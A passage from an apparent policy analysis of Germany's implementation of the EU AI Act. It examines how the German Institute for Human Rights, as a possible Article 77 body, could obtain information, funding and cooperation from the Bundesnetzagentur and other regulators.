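Market surveillance authorities also generally may not collect classified material from public bodies, or data that would endanger source protection. They can make exceptions in individual cases, for example when there are concrete signs of a particularly serious breach. Where no exception applies, the institute could not obtain this material through them.

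### The dispute over the Bundesnetzagentur's role

The AI Act allowed Germany to give these sensitive areas to its data protection authorities. The government argued that this would leave companies and public offices unsure whom to contact and make authorities compete for scarce AI specialists. It added that data protection authorities focus mainly on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation, which could lead them to interpret the AI Act differently.

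That choice could make access harder for an Article 77 body. The regulator that decides whether a request meets the legal conditions was chosen partly for its experience with product rules. The institute might have to explain to it why a missing breakdown by disability matters, while a data protection authority might see the problem at once. For testing, the government's argument is more convincing, because tests need technical staff and equipment that are easier to maintain in one place.

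The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) records that opposition parties questioned the chamber's independence. The Left Party argued that having the same people lead the agency and the chamber probably did not meet the AI Act's requirements. The Greens wanted a more separate body, modelled on the rules for supervising online platforms. The government held that the chamber could sit inside an existing agency as long as nobody could supervise it or give it instructions.

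The objection has some force because the Bundesnetzagentur must also promote AI innovation. The people who decide on requests about police and asylum systems therefore lead an agency with an interest in the wider use of AI. The ban on instructions protects them from a ministry but does not remove the agency's duty to promote innovation.

The Greens also proposed that data protection authorities write binding guidelines on data protection for market surveillance authorities. They called for clearer rules on cooperation to protect privacy and equal treatment, including a shared digital platform for the authorities. The committee rejected their motion with the votes of the governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, and of the AfD.

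### What regulators must share

The KI-MIG mentions Article 77 bodies in its rules on complaints and cooperation. When a specific investigation affects their responsibilities, market surveillance authorities and Article 77 bodies must tell each other what measures they intend to take. While carrying out those measures, they must share the observations and findings that the other needs for its tasks under the AI Act or the KI-MIG.

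They may exchange personal data and trade secrets where strictly necessary, and may use the information in their own proceedings. A Bundesnetzagentur official would therefore have a clear legal basis for sending the institute a confidential technical file. The KI-MIG sets no deadline for sending it.

These rules would help the institute only if it counted as an Article 77 body. The law also covers "other authorities", but the institute, as a registered association, would struggle to qualify as one. The memorandum lists the states' anti-discrimination offices among the bodies to involve, but only if Germany has named them under Article 77. This suggests that the government treats naming as a condition, although the AI Act arguably does not require it.

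The memorandum also shows that the government can involve a body without giving it formal powers. Under it, regulators are to consult the federal agency for the protection of children and young people in the media, although that agency has no role of its own under the AI Act. The stated reason is that the Act's recitals refer to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The institute monitors that convention in Germany, so the same reasoning would support consulting it on systems that affect children.

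### Complaints as a source of information

The KI-MIG makes the Bundesnetzagentur the central point for complaints about breaches of the AI Act. If a complaint also falls within the responsibility of an Article 77 body, the agency must forward it to that body, which gives the body one way to learn of problems.

This rule might have little effect for the institute, even after a formal notification. The Bundesnetzagentur could conclude that no complaint falls within the institute's responsibility because the institute cannot take up individual cases. The institute could reply that it would use complaints to find patterns for its monitoring work. The two bodies would need to settle this early.

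The institute can also file complaints itself under Article 85 of the AI Act, as anyone can, whether or not it is on the official list. The market surveillance authority must take the complaint into account, but the institute would gain no right to see the file.

### Posts and money

The memorandum estimates that the Bundesnetzagentur needs 43 posts and about €13.5 million a year from 2026 to 2028. The money also pays for IT systems and a regulatory sandbox. The table compares this with the estimates for several other federal bodies.

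| Body | Estimated posts | Estimated yearly cost | On the German Article 77 list in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 43 | €13.5 million | No |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 | €2.5 million | No |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 | €1.0 million | No |
| Federal Commissioner for Data Protection | 4.6 | €1.0 million | Yes |
| Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency | About 2.5 | €0.25 million, working time only | Yes |
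| German Institute for Human Rights | No entry | No entry | No |

The figure of 2.5 posts for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency comes from dividing the memorandum's estimate of 4,000 hours of work a year by 1,600 hours per post, the rate implied by its figures for other authorities.

On the same basis, the Bundesnetzagentur's 43 posts include about 18 for market surveillance itself, six for complaints, four for its coordination centre and nearly six for approving and monitoring companies' tests in real-world conditions. An Article 77 body can request a different kind of test, for which the memorandum has no separate estimate.

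The estimates for the two Article 77 bodies also leave out much of the work that Article 77 involves. The data protection commissioner's posts are for regular meetings with the Bundesnetzagentur, joint guidelines and discussions of difficult cases. The Anti-Discrimination Agency's hours are for exchanging information with regulators. Neither description includes reading technical files or designing tests. One explanation is that the accounting method excludes costs that come directly from the EU regulation.

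Even these estimates do not guarantee money. The Anti-Discrimination Agency is missing from the memorandum's separate list of additional budget spending. The government wants the relevant departments to absorb federal bodies' extra costs within their own budgets and leaves the details to the yearly budget negotiations. Formal notification alone would therefore be unlikely to bring the institute new staff.

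The AfD criticised the whole structure as too expensive, citing the 43 new posts and the estimated €49 million a year in extra administrative work, about two thirds of which falls on the states and municipalities. The Greens and the Left Party argued that the authorities needed more resources.

### Whom the duty to provide resources protects

Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to give their national competent authorities (the market surveillance and notifying authorities) adequate technical, financial and human resources. According to the memorandum, the article requires each authority to have its own AI specialists, and this requirement justifies a shared centre of expertise.

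Article 77 contains no similar duty. The institute has some protection because the Paris Principles call for adequate funding and the Bundestag pays for its core work, but that protection concerns the institution as a whole. If the Bundestag gave the institute the Article 77 powers without extra money, it could meet the new demand only by taking staff from other work or finding project funding.

Project funding has supported the institute's reporting on human trafficking, but it would be less suitable here because ministries and their agencies may use the systems that the institute wants to examine. Core funding from the Bundestag would avoid this conflict.

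### What a small team could do

The institute would need at least one person who can read a technical file and recognise what is missing. A lawyer can identify the relevant right but may not notice that a company tested its system on unsuitable data. The estimate for the data protection commissioner is about €225,000 per post, including equipment and overheads. At that rate, a technical specialist and a lawyer would cost about €450,000 a year.

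Together they would have about 3,200 working hours. If each spent six full weeks on a typical case, the team could complete six or seven cases a year but would have no time left for meetings, training or publications. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that the institute would have to choose a few systems with wide effects.

Outside expertise would still be necessary. According to the memorandum, even the Bundesnetzagentur needs external experts because its staff often have broad knowledge but lack specialist skills in particular areas of AI. The agency may also hire outside help for technical work when it uses its investigative powers. This could help with a test that the institute requests, because the institute would not have to build its own laboratory.

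The agency's coordination centre is a less certain source of help. It must give expert support to market surveillance and notifying authorities on request, but the KI-MIG does not give Article 77 bodies the same right. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Germany's Coordination and Competence Centre for the AI Act (KoKIVO)* likewise describes a service that saves regulators from building their own expertise. The centre must regularly involve civil society and researchers, and may offer training more widely. The institute could therefore expect to be consulted, but not to receive help with individual cases.

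### Knowing which systems are in use

The institute would also need to know which AI systems public offices and companies use. The EU database will help once providers have to register their high-risk systems. For critical infrastructure, the Bundestag committee added a non-public German register. The Bundesnetzagentur may pass information from that register to other bodies with a role under the AI Act, but only if its own tasks require it.

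The rejected Green motion went further and called for a public register of AI in the federal administration, with details of how offices use each system and how it affects fundamental rights. Without such a register, the institute would depend more on complaints, journalists and the disability organisations it already consults.

Public offices also have less reason than companies to keep their records in order. The KI-MIG sets fines of up to €50,000 for providers that fail to give authorities required documents or access to logs, and for deployers that fail to carry out a required fundamental rights impact assessment. But it exempts public bodies. A welfare office that never wrote its assessment would face no fine, and the institute would have no assessment to review.

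### Working agreements and the first review

A written agreement with the Bundesnetzagentur could settle some questions the law leaves open, such as who receives a request, how quickly the agency answers and how the institute stores confidential files. It could also specify when the institute helps design a test. The KI-MIG neither requires nor prevents such an agreement. The three states that have given the institute disability mandates would be natural places to seek similar agreements with state regulators.

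The committee's version of the law requires the government to review the supervisory structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. That is about eight weeks after the main duties for Annex III systems begin, so there will be little experience with Article 77 requests to review. A fuller evaluation must follow by July 2029. It must consider whether the competent authorities have enough money and staff, and take account of civil society organisations' views, but it does not specifically cover the resources of Article 77 bodies.
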